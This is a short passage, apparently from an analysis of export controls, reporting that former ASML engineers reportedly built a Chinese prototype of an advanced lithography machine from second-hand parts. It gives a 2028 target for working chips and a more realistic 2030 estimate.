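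A government that withholds an asset also has to guard the knowledge of how to make it. CSIS cites reports that former ASML engineers have built a Chinese prototype of ASML's most advanced lithography machine, using parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though TrendForce reports that people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic.
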